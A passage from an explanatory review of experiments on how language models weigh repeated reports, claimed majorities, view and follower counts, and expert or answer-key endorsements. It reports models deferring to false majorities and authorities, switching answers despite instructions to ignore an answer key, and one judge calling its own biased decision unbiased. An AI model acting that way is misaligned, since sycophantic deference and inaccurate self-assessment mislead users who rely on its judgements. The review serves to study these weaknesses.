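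The second account may also have had so little effect because it added only a few words to the shared table's heading. A model could easily give those words little weight, while a repeated table fills a large part of the prompt. The experiment shows that repeated text has a strong effect, but it may understate how much models respond to a second supporter who is more prominent.

### Does repetition work on other tasks and newer models?

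The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. They had to choose A or B and could not write out any reasoning or decline to answer. Later experiments suggest that repetition still affects some models, but its effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models news reports containing false claims about invented people, with no conflicting version, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

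| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 0 | 71 | 34 |
| phi4 | 21 | 62 | 90 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 61 | 76 | 100 |

For phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, copies from a single outlet raised acceptance considerably, and copies from different outlets raised it further. For Llama 3.2, only copies from different outlets raised acceptance. This seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, who also tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and found that repeating a table from one account led the model to accept it.

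The difference in task may explain this. A model has little other basis for choosing between two equally plausible dates, so a weak cue can decide the answer, whereas it can call a single claim false. In Powers and colleagues' experiment, a verification mark also acted as a tie-breaker between two contradictory posts.

Metales and colleagues also let the models answer "unsure". With one report, phi4 accepted 33% of the false claims and answered "unsure" to nearly all the rest. With three copies from different outlets, it accepted 96%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% with one report, 59% with three copies, and 100% when the three reports had different wording. It had accepted 64% with one report when it had to answer true or false, so the "unsure" option greatly reduced its acceptance of single reports, but it did not reduce phi4's. Copies moved both models from "unsure" to "true", so forcing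 models to choose does not fully explain the influence of repeated reports.

How much a report sways a model depends on what the model already knows. Without any report, phi4 accepted almost none of the false claims about invented people, but three copies of a report raised its acceptance to 90%. When the false claims contradicted well-known facts, three copies raised it only from 7% to 24%. Schuster and colleagues' invented facts were well suited to isolating the effect of a source, but they probably produced larger effects than familiar facts would.

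Repeating a report had little effect on most of the newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested, changing the choices of nine of the 11 with usable results by 7 points or less. Claude Opus 4.7 moved 17 points towards the repeated report, while GPT-6 Sol moved 23 points away from it. Most models responded more strongly when two speakers relied on separate original records than when they shared one, so these models were at least partly distinguishing new evidence from repetition. GPT-5.4's choices changed by 75 points when the records were separate.

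In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) told models how reliable each report was and how closely reports from the same source depended on one another. This information determines the exact probability of the disputed fact, so the models' answers could be checked against it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but three of 5,952 answers. In a follow-up that described the dependence only in words, Claude Opus 5.5 was that close in 32% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 44%.

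Two of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested did much worse, even with full information. When three agreeing reports were certain to be identical, and so worth only one report, Qwen2.5-32B treated them as worth about 3.4 independent reports and Gemma-3-27B as worth about 5.5. The best models of late 2026 can clearly avoid double counting when they know how the reports are related, but a chatbot reading several web pages rarely has that information.

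### Why an instruction was not enough

Schuster and colleagues first added an instruction to the prompt to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility before deciding. This strengthened the models' original source preferences and reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They then added that simple repetition should not influence the choice. This worked slightly better, but only Llama-3.1-70B, which repetition had affected least, returned to its original ranking.

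One explanation is that the models were asked to assess the sources first but had to answer immediately with a single letter, so they had no room to write out the assessment. The instruction's wording matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models responded far more to the observers' track records when given an explicit rule for weighing evidence. Adding the rule to an organised list of the same evidence increased one model's response by 39 points and the other's by 47.

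Instructions can also be wrong for the situation. Shao and colleagues told models to count each source only once, which is right for exact copies but discards information when a source provides several partly independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction and became less accurate, because they had already been weighing the reports correctly.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

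The second remedy was to change the model itself. Schuster and colleagues started with two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a teacher and a student. They kept the teacher fixed and added a small set of trainable weights to the student, leaving its original weights unchanged.

They prepared 1,500 examples, based on just 12 of the fictional entries, and set aside 225 of the examples to decide when to stop training. Each example had a plain version, with two conflicting tables, and a repeated version, in which one of the tables appeared twice. They wanted the student to answer both versions as the teacher answered the plain one.

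Training adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss. Here the loss has two parts:

loss = λ × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + (1 − λ) × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The first part keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table is repeated. (One version of the paper prints the plain and repeated prompts the other way round in the second part. Taken literally, that would teach the student to imitate the effect of repetition, which is the opposite of what Schuster and colleagues describe.)

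Suppose the teacher gives the government agency's answer a 70% chance on the plain version, but the student gives it only 30% when the anonymous account's table appears twice. D is then about 0.34. If training raises the student's figure to 60%, D falls to about 0.02. The setting λ controls the balance between the two parts, and at the value used, 0.2, the second part has four times the weight of the first. The final 200 training steps used only the first part, to recover more of the original preferences.

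Schuster and colleagues then tested the student on the other 361 fictional entries. The training examples had used newspapers and people as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media accounts. Success would mean that the student had learned something about repetition that also applied to types of sources it had not seen in training.

Training largely removed the effect of repetition while keeping most of the preference for the government agency. Before training, repeating a table that had no source shifted the preference by 45.9 points when the table competed with the agency. After training, the shift was 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The preference for the agency without repetition fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so the student model kept about 72.5% of it. Schuster and colleagues report these averages over seven training runs as the best reduction in repetition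 bias and the lowest share of the original preference kept. In an earlier version of the paper, they combined training with the credibility instruction and reported a reduction of up to 99.8%, with at least 88.8% of the preference kept. The size of the benefit may therefore depend quite heavily on how the training is done.

The remedy has a drawback even in the published version, since the student model lost over a quarter of its preference for the agency. It has also been shown to work on only one small model, with neatly formatted tables and exact repeats. A model trained this way might also give too little weight to two sources that reached the same conclusion independently.

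Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem in their experiment, but say that duplicates are harder to identify in real collections of documents. Metales and colleagues tested removing duplicates from a simulated stream of news by showing each model only one report from every group of detected copies. The share of copied false claims that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by no more than 4.2 points on average. But their detector, which looked for matching text, found none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. A second detector, which checked whether a report contained any new names or figures, caught 81% to 91% of the reworded articles, but only 17% of the real articles that journalists had adapted from a shared source, because journalists usually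 add details.

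## View counts, follower counts and majority votes

A model may treat a table that appears twice as a sign of agreement. Other experiments give the model a direct measure of agreement or popularity, such as the percentage of people who prefer an answer, the views on a video or the followers of an account. Claims about majority preference strongly swayed many models released up to early 2025 but have much less effect on the newest ones. There is less evidence on view counts, and the main experiment found the opposite of a bandwagon effect.

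### Telling a judge what most people prefer

The first tests used model judges, which are language models that decide which of two answers is better. Developers use them to compare chatbots because human judges are slow and expensive. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), Koo, Lee and colleagues had 16 models judge pairs of answers to 50 questions. They labelled the answers "System Star" and "System Square" to hide which models had written them. After the instructions, they added a made-up statistic, such as "85% believe that System Star is better."

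Ten of the 16 models followed the supposed majority more than 70% of the time, including ChatGPT at 86%. Koo and colleagues calculated that a judge choosing at random would follow it about 25% of the time, probably because each pair appeared in both orders and the judge had to follow the majority both times to be counted. People who took a similar test followed it 47% of the time, so they were swayed too, but less than most of the models.

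Another of their tests replaced the majority in the extra sentence with something irrelevant, such as that System Star likes to eat oranges and apples. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, chose the answer named in this sentence 78% of the time, almost as often as it followed the majority (81%), so it may simply have favoured whichever answer the extra sentence mentioned. ChatGPT chose the answer named in the irrelevant sentence only 6% of the time, so the majority itself evidently influenced its choices.

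GPT-4 followed the majority 0% of the time. The majority statistic probably still influenced its judgements, because a judge that ignored it would agree with the majority fairly often by coincidence. GPT-4 may have avoided answers because the majority supposedly preferred them, which economists call the snob effect.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that can detect both a bandwagon effect and a snob effect. The model chooses between two opinions, A and B, and is told that most people favour A. The opinions then swap labels, but the model is still told that most people favour A. A model that ignores the majority picks the same opinion both times, so its answer changes from one letter to the other. A model that answers A both times shows a bandwagon effect, and one that answers B both times shows a snob effect.

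Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six stronger judges with CALM, their set of tests for 12 biases. For the bandwagon effect, they added a sentence such as "90% believe that R1 is better" to the instructions. For authority bias, they added a fake citation to an answer, such as a book that does not exist. They measured how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. Because verdicts sometimes change even when the prompt does not, they also sent the original prompt a second time.

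The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

| Judge | Same prompt again | Majority claimed | Irrelevant sentence | Fake reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5 | 61.0 | 87.8 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4 | 71.0 | 78.5 | 77.9 |

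Claude 3.5 was the most resistant judge overall but the most responsive to a majority. The majority changed about 30 percentage points more of its verdicts than repetition did, while an irrelevant sentence changed only about 4 points more than repetition. For GPT-4o, a sentence about one assistant's love of pasta changed as many verdicts as the majority did, so GPT-4o's result is weak evidence of a bandwagon effect. These figures include any verdicts that moved away from the majority.

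The size of the claimed majority made no significant difference. This is a better sign of bias than the changed verdicts, because a judge that treated the majority as evidence should respond more to a large majority than to a narrow one. Among fake references, invented web addresses had less influence than invented books and quotations.

### Retests on reasoning models and newer judges

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which might help them resist a misleading cue. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained to imitate it, with three ordinary ones. They used four sets of preference questions, where the correct answer is the one people had preferred, and multiple-choice questions in four factual subjects. They attributed the wrong answer to either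 a majority or an authority.

Averaging their results over the five models and the four sets of each kind gives the following changes in accuracy.

| | Wrong answer has a majority | Wrong answer has an authority |
|---|---|---|
| Preference questions | 71% → 46% | 69% → 71% |
| Factual questions | 65% → 63% | 65% → 51% |

The majority influenced judgements on preference questions, and the authority influenced those on factual questions. This is fairly sensible, because what most people prefer is direct evidence of which answer people will have chosen but weak evidence about a chemistry problem. The statistic was false, but the judge had no way to detect that. The difference may also be partly due to format, since the preference questions had two options and the factual ones had ten.

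On one preference set, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%. But DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model from the same family, lost more accuracy than R1 on all four preference sets, and GPT-4o, also a non-reasoning model, lost the least. These figures do not support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majorities. Reasoning may have made R1 somewhat more resistant than V3.

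Small differences in these results mean little. Without a cue, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70% on a preference set in the majority experiment and 54% on the same set in the authority experiment. Scores appeared to rise when an authority was attached to wrong answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to more careful checking, but it could easily be the same kind of noise.

Two studies from October 2026 tested newer judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran CALM's tests with several improvements. CALM had always put the better answer first, so they shuffled the order. They always claimed majority support, from 60% to 90%, for the worse answer. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they repeated the same prompt, and counted a judge as biased only if the remaining effect was clearly above 5 percentage points.

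By this standard, one of the two language models from 2024 showed a bandwagon effect, but none of the five from 2026 did. The newer models included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Five of eight typed decision models also showed the effect. These models return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text, and are much cheaper to run. Most are language models that developers have adapted for this purpose.

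The language models wrote a short explanation before each verdict, which may have helped them discount the majority. Developers may also have trained them to resist such cues. The comparison cannot separate these two possible causes, because the typed decision models differ from the language models in both their training and how they answer. It does suggest that a newer model may still be susceptible to the bandwagon effect when it has to answer immediately.

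Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* that fabricated citations still mislead models. With a majority cue, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 95.4% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 88.4% and Gemma 4 90.2%. When the wrong answer came with fabricated citations, their accuracy was 78.8%, 71.2% and 51.0% respectively, which put Gemma 4 close to chance.

These figures do not measure the effect of the citations alone. The two tests used different questions, and the study gives no blind accuracy for either. The researchers also told a language model to strengthen the wrong answers with citations, institutional names and scholarly jargon and to weaken the correct ones, so a judge may have responded to the quality of the writing as well as to the supposed source.

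Warning the judge about authority bias before it decided raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Asking the judge to review its own decision for bias helped less. Of the 106 cases Claude had got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the review 28. In a typical failed review, Claude identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its original decision unbiased. In both methods the researchers told the judge which bias to look for, but a person asking a chatbot about a post would rarely know which one to name. A general request to look for bias raised Claude's accuracy by only 2 points.

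### False videos with up to 10 billion views

Engagement figures, unlike the majorities in these tests, do not show what anyone thinks of a claim. Huang and colleagues tested how these figures affect AI judgements of the 100 false Chinese health videos in their dataset, and expected a bandwagon effect.

The researchers combined the statistics of the ten most-liked false videos to get a baseline of 10 million views, 550,000 likes, 373,000 shares and 50,000 comments. They then multiplied or divided these figures by powers of ten to create nine levels of popularity. The lowest level had 100 views, 5 likes, 3 shares and no comments, and the highest had 10 billion views, 550 million likes, 373 million shares and 50 million comments.

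The researchers added one sentence after the material to be checked: "This short video has received [A] views, [B] likes, [C] shares, and [D] comments." GPT-4o, o3, Qwen-VL-Max and Qwen2.5-VL rated the videos at every level of these counts. The researchers ran the test once with the written claim alone and once with the video's frames and transcript.

The models' belief scores on the false videos rose with popularity, whereas they would have fallen if popularity had made the models more trusting. Huang and colleagues suggest that high popularity figures make a model more confident in its first judgement, and they say that the figures did not make the models trust misinformation. Yet they conclude that models show "significant Herd Effects". Their results do not support that conclusion, at least if the term means the effect they set out to find.

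### Confidence or suspicion

The scores could also have risen because the models treated popularity as a warning sign. Training text contains many articles about viral health rumours, so a model may associate a health claim that has millions of shares with misinformation. A more suspicious model would judge both true and false videos more harshly, whereas a more confident one would reject false videos and accept true ones more firmly.

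The belief score on false videos cannot separate them. The table shows how three imaginary videos would be rated if popularity moved each rating by one point, with belief scores in brackets. Higher ratings mean more confidence that a video contains misinformation.

| Video | First rating | More confident | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, rejected | 5 (33) | 6 (67) | 6 (67) |
| False, accepted | 3 (0) | 2 (0) | 4 (0) |
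| True, accepted | 3 (33) | 2 (67) | 4 (0) |

The average score for the two false videos rises from 17 to 33 under either explanation. The true video's score rises if the model has become more confident and falls if it has become more suspicious, so a test on true videos would distinguish the two explanations. The false videos' individual ratings could also help, because the second video's rating moves in opposite directions under the two explanations, even though its score stays at 0.

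The score cannot fall below 0, so popularity may also have increased trust in some false videos even though the average score rose. This matters most for the two Qwen models, which scored below 25 on false videos when given the frames and transcript but no engagement figures.

A model might also distrust videos with the largest figures because the numbers look fake. Ten billion views is nearly ten for each of China's 1.05 billion short-video users, and 550 million likes is about 390 times the highest count in the dataset. If this happens, the scores should rise mainly at the top levels, and a retest limited to realistic figures would show a smaller effect.

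Studies of people do not suggest a strong bandwagon effect on belief either. Likes and shares made people slightly more sceptical in the 2024 experiments on headlines. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) compared headlines that had no engagement figures with headlines that had low, medium or high figures. The level of engagement shown had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were or how willing they were to share them.

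### Circulation and follower counts

A newspaper's circulation and an account's follower count also measure popularity, but of the source rather than the claim. Schuster and colleagues tested both by giving models two conflicting versions of a fact, attributed to invented newspapers with different circulations or to invented accounts with different follower counts. All 13 models tended to favour the version from the more popular source.

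The sources were invented and the facts were equally plausible, so a model had little besides the number to help it choose. The preference might therefore be too weak to outweigh other evidence.

Forcing a model to choose might create a preference it would not otherwise show. Schuster and colleagues checked this for their main comparison of governments, newspapers and individuals by adding the option "Can't be answered". Most models rarely chose it, even though they had too little information to answer, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the source types in the same order. The check did not cover circulation or follower counts.

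*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports a less consistent pattern. The researchers replaced the names of real news outlets with credentials such as their number of followers on X. In one test, they asked twelve models directly which of two such sources was better. In another, the models read two news stories with the same meaning, each from a different source, and chose which story had higher journalistic standards.

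Some of the models favoured sources with more followers, and others favoured those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini tended to favour sources with fewer followers when the researchers asked it directly, but sources with more followers when it had to choose between stories. Schuster and colleagues also found this kind of reversal.

The models also treated an outlet's age inconsistently, responding differently to its age in years than to the year it was established, although both give the same information. They responded much more consistently to a journal's h5-index, which measures how often researchers cite its recent papers. Unlike a follower count, the h5-index has a fairly settled meaning as a sign of academic standing.

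The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they asked different questions and only two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were tested in both. A model can reasonably treat a large outlet as more likely to have a date right without rating popular outlets higher on journalistic standards. A more cautious conclusion is that models often use follower counts, but whether a higher count raises or lowers a source's credibility depends on the model and the question.

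### Engagement with fact-checking notes

Models might trust popular content if they assume that good content attracts attention. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this assumption. The study uses an archive of 42,853 notes spanning 36 months from Weibo Annotations, a feature of the Chinese social media platform Weibo that lets users submit notes correcting or adding to other people's posts.

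Researchers asked models to rate each note's quality and, separately, to predict its total number of likes, comments and reposts. Quality covered relevance, supporting evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency. They then measured the correlation between quality and engagement, both in the models' answers and in the real data, where humans had rated quality.

| | Correlation between quality and engagement |
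|---|---|
| Real notes | −0.006 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.085 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 0.229 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.274 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.316 |

The better notes were no more popular than the worse ones, but three of the four models predicted a clear but modest link between quality and popularity. Even for GPT-6 Astra, its quality ratings explain only about 10% of the variation in the engagement it predicted.

The models did not see the real engagement figures, so the experiment does not show that a high count would make them rate a note as more trustworthy. Their answers may not reflect any general assumption about popularity either. If a model used detail and writing quality both to rate notes and to predict engagement, its ratings and predictions would correlate anyway.

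Weibo's decisions probably weaken the link between a note's quality and the number of likes it receives. The platform reviews notes before displaying them, and a good note that few people see will attract few likes. How prominently Weibo displayed a note cannot be determined from its text. Fan and colleagues warn that a system that ranked notes by popularity could overlook valuable ones.

### What each number counts

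A view count only records how often something was watched or opened, and a like may have nothing to do with accuracy, so neither is much use as evidence unless accurate content tends to be more popular. The Weibo notes suggest that it need not be. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health information on social media, likewise found no strong correlation between a video's accuracy and its views, its likes or its account's follower count.

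A follower count mostly reflects what an account did before it made the claim. People may follow an account because it has been reliable, but also because it is funny, famous or run by a friend. The count is therefore weak evidence about a particular claim unless the model knows why people follow the account. A newspaper's circulation may be slightly better evidence, since a large paper can usually afford more reporters and has more readers who might notice a mistake.

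A majority vote can be much stronger evidence than a view or follower count because the voters have answered the question at issue. Suppose that each of 101 people has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether a claim is true. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the other 100 copy the first person, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, even though the vote is unanimous. Participants in the 2024 headline experiments also treated other people's judgements as stronger evidence than other people's likes.

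The experiments on models also put these numbers in different places. Koo and colleagues and Ye and colleagues put the majority's preference alongside the judge's instructions, where a model might take it as guidance from whoever set the task. Huang and colleagues put the engagement figures after the claim, as facts about the video. A direct comparison would keep the claim, the number and its position the same, and change only whether a million people had watched the video, followed the account or judged the claim true.

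## Wrong answers endorsed by experts, teachers and answer keys

Wang and colleagues found that models lost more accuracy on factual questions when an authority endorsed a wrong answer than when a majority did. In other experiments, most models followed a physician more readily than a medical student, and an official answer key more readily than a teacher, although none of these sources gave a reason for the answer. The size of the effect depends heavily on how well the model can answer unaided and on whether it can reason before answering.

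### Students, residents and physicians

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in maths, law and medicine. They wrote nine versions of each question, one with no endorsement and eight with an added line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." In those eight, people of four different ranks each endorsed the right answer once and a wrong answer once. The medical ranks were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. The maths ranks ran from high-school student to professor, and the legal ranks from undergraduate to senior counsel.

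They compared each endorsed version with the blind one using three measures:

- **Change in accuracy** is the accuracy with the endorsement minus the accuracy without it.
- **Robustness** is the share of questions on which the model's answer stays the same, whether that answer is right or wrong.
- **Change in entropy** shows whether the model has become more or less certain. Entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives each option. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and highest when all the options are equally likely, so a fall means more confidence.

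In the blind condition, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, correctly answered 54.3% of the medical exam questions in MedQA. The table shows how each endorsement changed its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
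| Physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The model's accuracy was 92.4% when a physician endorsed the right answer and 18.7% when a physician endorsed a wrong one. The model kept the answer it had given without an endorsement on 80% of questions when a first-year student endorsed a wrong option, but on only 38.6% when a physician did. The model was so often wrong unaided that endorsements from a physician who was right only half the time would have raised its accuracy by about one percentage point.

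Mammen and colleagues conclude that expert endorsements also make models more confident in their own wrong answers. The model's entropy fell by 0.261 when the physician endorsed a wrong answer and rose by 0.131 when the first-year student did. These averages include questions the model still got right, but over 80% of its answers were wrong after the physician's endorsement, so the conclusion is plausible.

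The first-year student's endorsement did more harm when the student endorsed the right answer. Mammen and colleagues describe the endorsement's effect as near zero, but their table shows a drop of 12.7 points. The model seems to have avoided answers that a beginner favoured, which resembles the snob effect in the tests of majorities. Two Gemma models similarly lost 8 to 9 points when the student was right and gained 1 to 2 when the student was wrong.

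Rank mattered much less on the maths questions. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 55.9 percentage points when a high-school student endorsed the correct answer and by 59.1 when a professor did. The model had answered only 27.6% of these questions correctly in the blind condition, so it had little basis for rejecting anyone's suggestion.

Comparisons between ranks are more reliable than comparisons with the blind condition. On MedQA, a first-year student's endorsement of a wrong answer raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 18 points, while a physician's lowered it by 6 points. The increase presumably occurred because adding any line changed how the model handled the prompt. The rest of the prompt was the same in both cases, so the 24-point difference is still good evidence that rank matters.

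In a follow-up, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) had each of the four medical endorsers support the same wrong answer. The physician's endorsement reduced accuracy from roughly 60% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B. The first-year student's endorsement had almost no effect.

Joswin and colleagues discuss a contrary study in which stated expertise changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4%. Users in that study described their own skill, often in a field unrelated to the question. A user's claim to be advanced in statistics may reasonably count for little on a biology question, so both results can be right.

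These tests mostly used small models. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not become more likely to accept wrong answers when a source endorsed them, but most of the other models did, including when a note named a verified source. Mammen and colleagues also reduced the physician's influence by subtracting an activation direction, a pattern in a model's internal numbers.

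### Does reasoning first help?

Mammen and colleagues tested 11 models, including four reasoning models, and concluded that the reasoning models were about as susceptible as the rest. But their method gave no model a chance to reason, because they read the probabilities of the option letters directly instead of letting the models write.

Judging by the blind scores, this seems to have made a large difference. The 11 models scored between 18% and 36% on the maths questions, which have five options, so guessing would give 20%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 25.7% on MedQA, about the same as guessing among four options. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.1% for the same model on MedQA in an ordinary test.

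The lack of reasoning may not be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, scored 31.3% on MedQA in the original experiment but about 60% in the follow-up, which also used letter probabilities. The follow-up's prompt explicitly asked for a single letter, which may have made those probabilities more meaningful. Either way, the original experiment cannot show whether reasoning protects a model from a misleading expert.

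In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models roughly 3,000 questions with known answers, with and without a note that a Stanford professor had suggested a wrong answer. Each model answered both immediately and after writing out its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of matched flips, meaning questions that a model answered correctly without the note but answered with the professor's wrong suggestion when the note was included.

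| Model | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| o3-mini | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9 | 20.7 |

Reasoning reduced the professor's influence on five of the six models but did not remove it. The reduction for Qwen2.5 7B was 63 points. The sixth model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was swayed more often after reasoning. The o3-mini result is harder to interpret because that model reasons internally even when the prompt asks for an immediate answer.

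Training a model to reason has less consistent effects. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, an authority's endorsement of wrong answers lowered DeepSeek-R1's maths score by 3 points, compared with 27 for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. But a reasoning model built from Llama 3.3 dropped more than Llama 3.3 itself, by 19 points against 12 on maths and 32 against 17 on history.

Christophe and colleagues conclude that reasoning versions of Qwen3 are especially vulnerable when a user claims to be a medical expert. However, their detailed results do not support this, because the figures for these models are identical with and without the claim.

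Their results for other models do show that both the claim of expertise and its position matter. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy on MedQA fell by 4.2 points when an ordinary user suggested a wrong answer and by 19.8 points when the user claimed to be an expert. When the researchers put the claim in the system prompt, where developers give a model its standing instructions, accuracy fell by 9.2 points.

### A professor, a friend and a dog

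Some of an expert's influence comes simply from suggesting an answer. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju et al., 2026) separated this from the effect of expertise by attributing the same suggestion to a professor, a friend or a dog. The researchers tested three reasoning models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 800 questions 200 to 500 times per source, so the researchers could estimate how the suggestion changed the probability of an answer.

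The professor had the most influence, and the friend and the dog had about equal influence. The dog's influence was still large. For Qwen 3.5 2B, the dog's suggestion multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 11 on average, enough to raise a probability of 25% to 79%. In one explanation, the model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

The question mattered as well as the source. If the dog easily swayed a model towards a particular answer, the professor usually did too, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.81. Guo and colleagues chose questions and suggested answers so that the blind probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The models were therefore unsure more often than they would be on an ordinary exam, which made them easier to sway.

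In another test, Guo and colleagues told two of the models how often the source was right. If a source picks the right answer from four options with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random, its endorsement should multiply an answer's odds by:

3*r* / (1 − *r*)

An endorsement from a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess and should not change the odds that the suggested answer is correct. A source that is right 95% of the time should multiply those odds by 57, and one that is right 5% of the time should divide them by about 6. But both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the source was described as right 25% of the time, or never. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the effect on the odds 361-fold, but the increase was about 4-fold in Qwen and 1.5-fold in Gemma 4 E2B.

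The models moved slightly towards the answer even when its source was "A malicious actor trying to mislead you". The shift was enough to raise a probability of 25% to about 34%. Both models moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use negative information in a simpler form. Guo and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the test on large models, so these results may not apply to the chatbots most people use.

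### Teachers and answer keys in an image

A suggested answer may sway a model even when its source has no authority, so a test of authority needs a control that suggests the same answer without any. *GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026) includes such a control and puts the endorsements in images, where a model has to read them as it would read a badge in a screenshot. Each image contains a question, a student's answer and a card with a conflicting answer. The four versions differ only in the card's heading, which is "alternative answer" (the control), "peer review", "teacher review" or "official answer key". The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently and to ignore all of these.

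The 60 questions describe practical trade-offs, each with two defensible answers. Dessai first asked Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 each question five times, with no answers or marks in the image, and kept a question only if the model gave the same answer at least four times. Of the 60 questions, 45 met this standard for all three models. In the main test, the student gave the answer the model preferred and the card gave the other one.

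The table shows how often the models chose the answer they had not preferred, averaged over these 45 questions.

| What the image contains | Other answer chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| Student gives the preferred answer, no card | 2.2 |
| Student gives the other answer, no card | 5.2 |
| Card headed "alternative answer" | 5.4 |
| Card headed "peer review" | 7.2 |
| Card headed "teacher review" | 12.3 |
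| Card headed "official answer key" | 24.9 |

Compared with the alternative answer, peer review added 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 5.7, so it may have had no effect. Teacher review added 6.9 points (3.2 to 11.1) and the official key added 19.5 (13.6 to 25.7). Only the heading changed, so the card's position and appearance cannot explain these differences. On each model's own full set of stable questions, the key added about 23 points for Gemini and Claude but 6 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

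Neither answer to these questions is wrong, so GradeTrap measures how often models switch answers, not how often they make mistakes. An official key is good evidence of which answer the examiner wants, and a model with no other instructions might reasonably follow it. Switching is a failure here because the prompt includes an instruction to ignore the key. The ambiguity probably also makes switching more likely, since a model can switch without choosing a wrong answer.

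Dessai also tried questions with definite answers on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Authority marks in the image sometimes led these models to answer wrongly despite the instruction, but Dessai did not measure how often.

### Human experts and other models

AI systems increasingly see answers from other AI systems, for example when several models work on a task together. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) compared how much human experts, friends and other language models influenced Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The study used 300 yes-or-no questions each on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. The prompt included an answer attributed to one, three, five or nine members of a group, and this answer was right about half the time.

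The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had endorsed it.

| Group of nine | Reading | Reasoning | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 36.5% | 39.0% | 63.9% |
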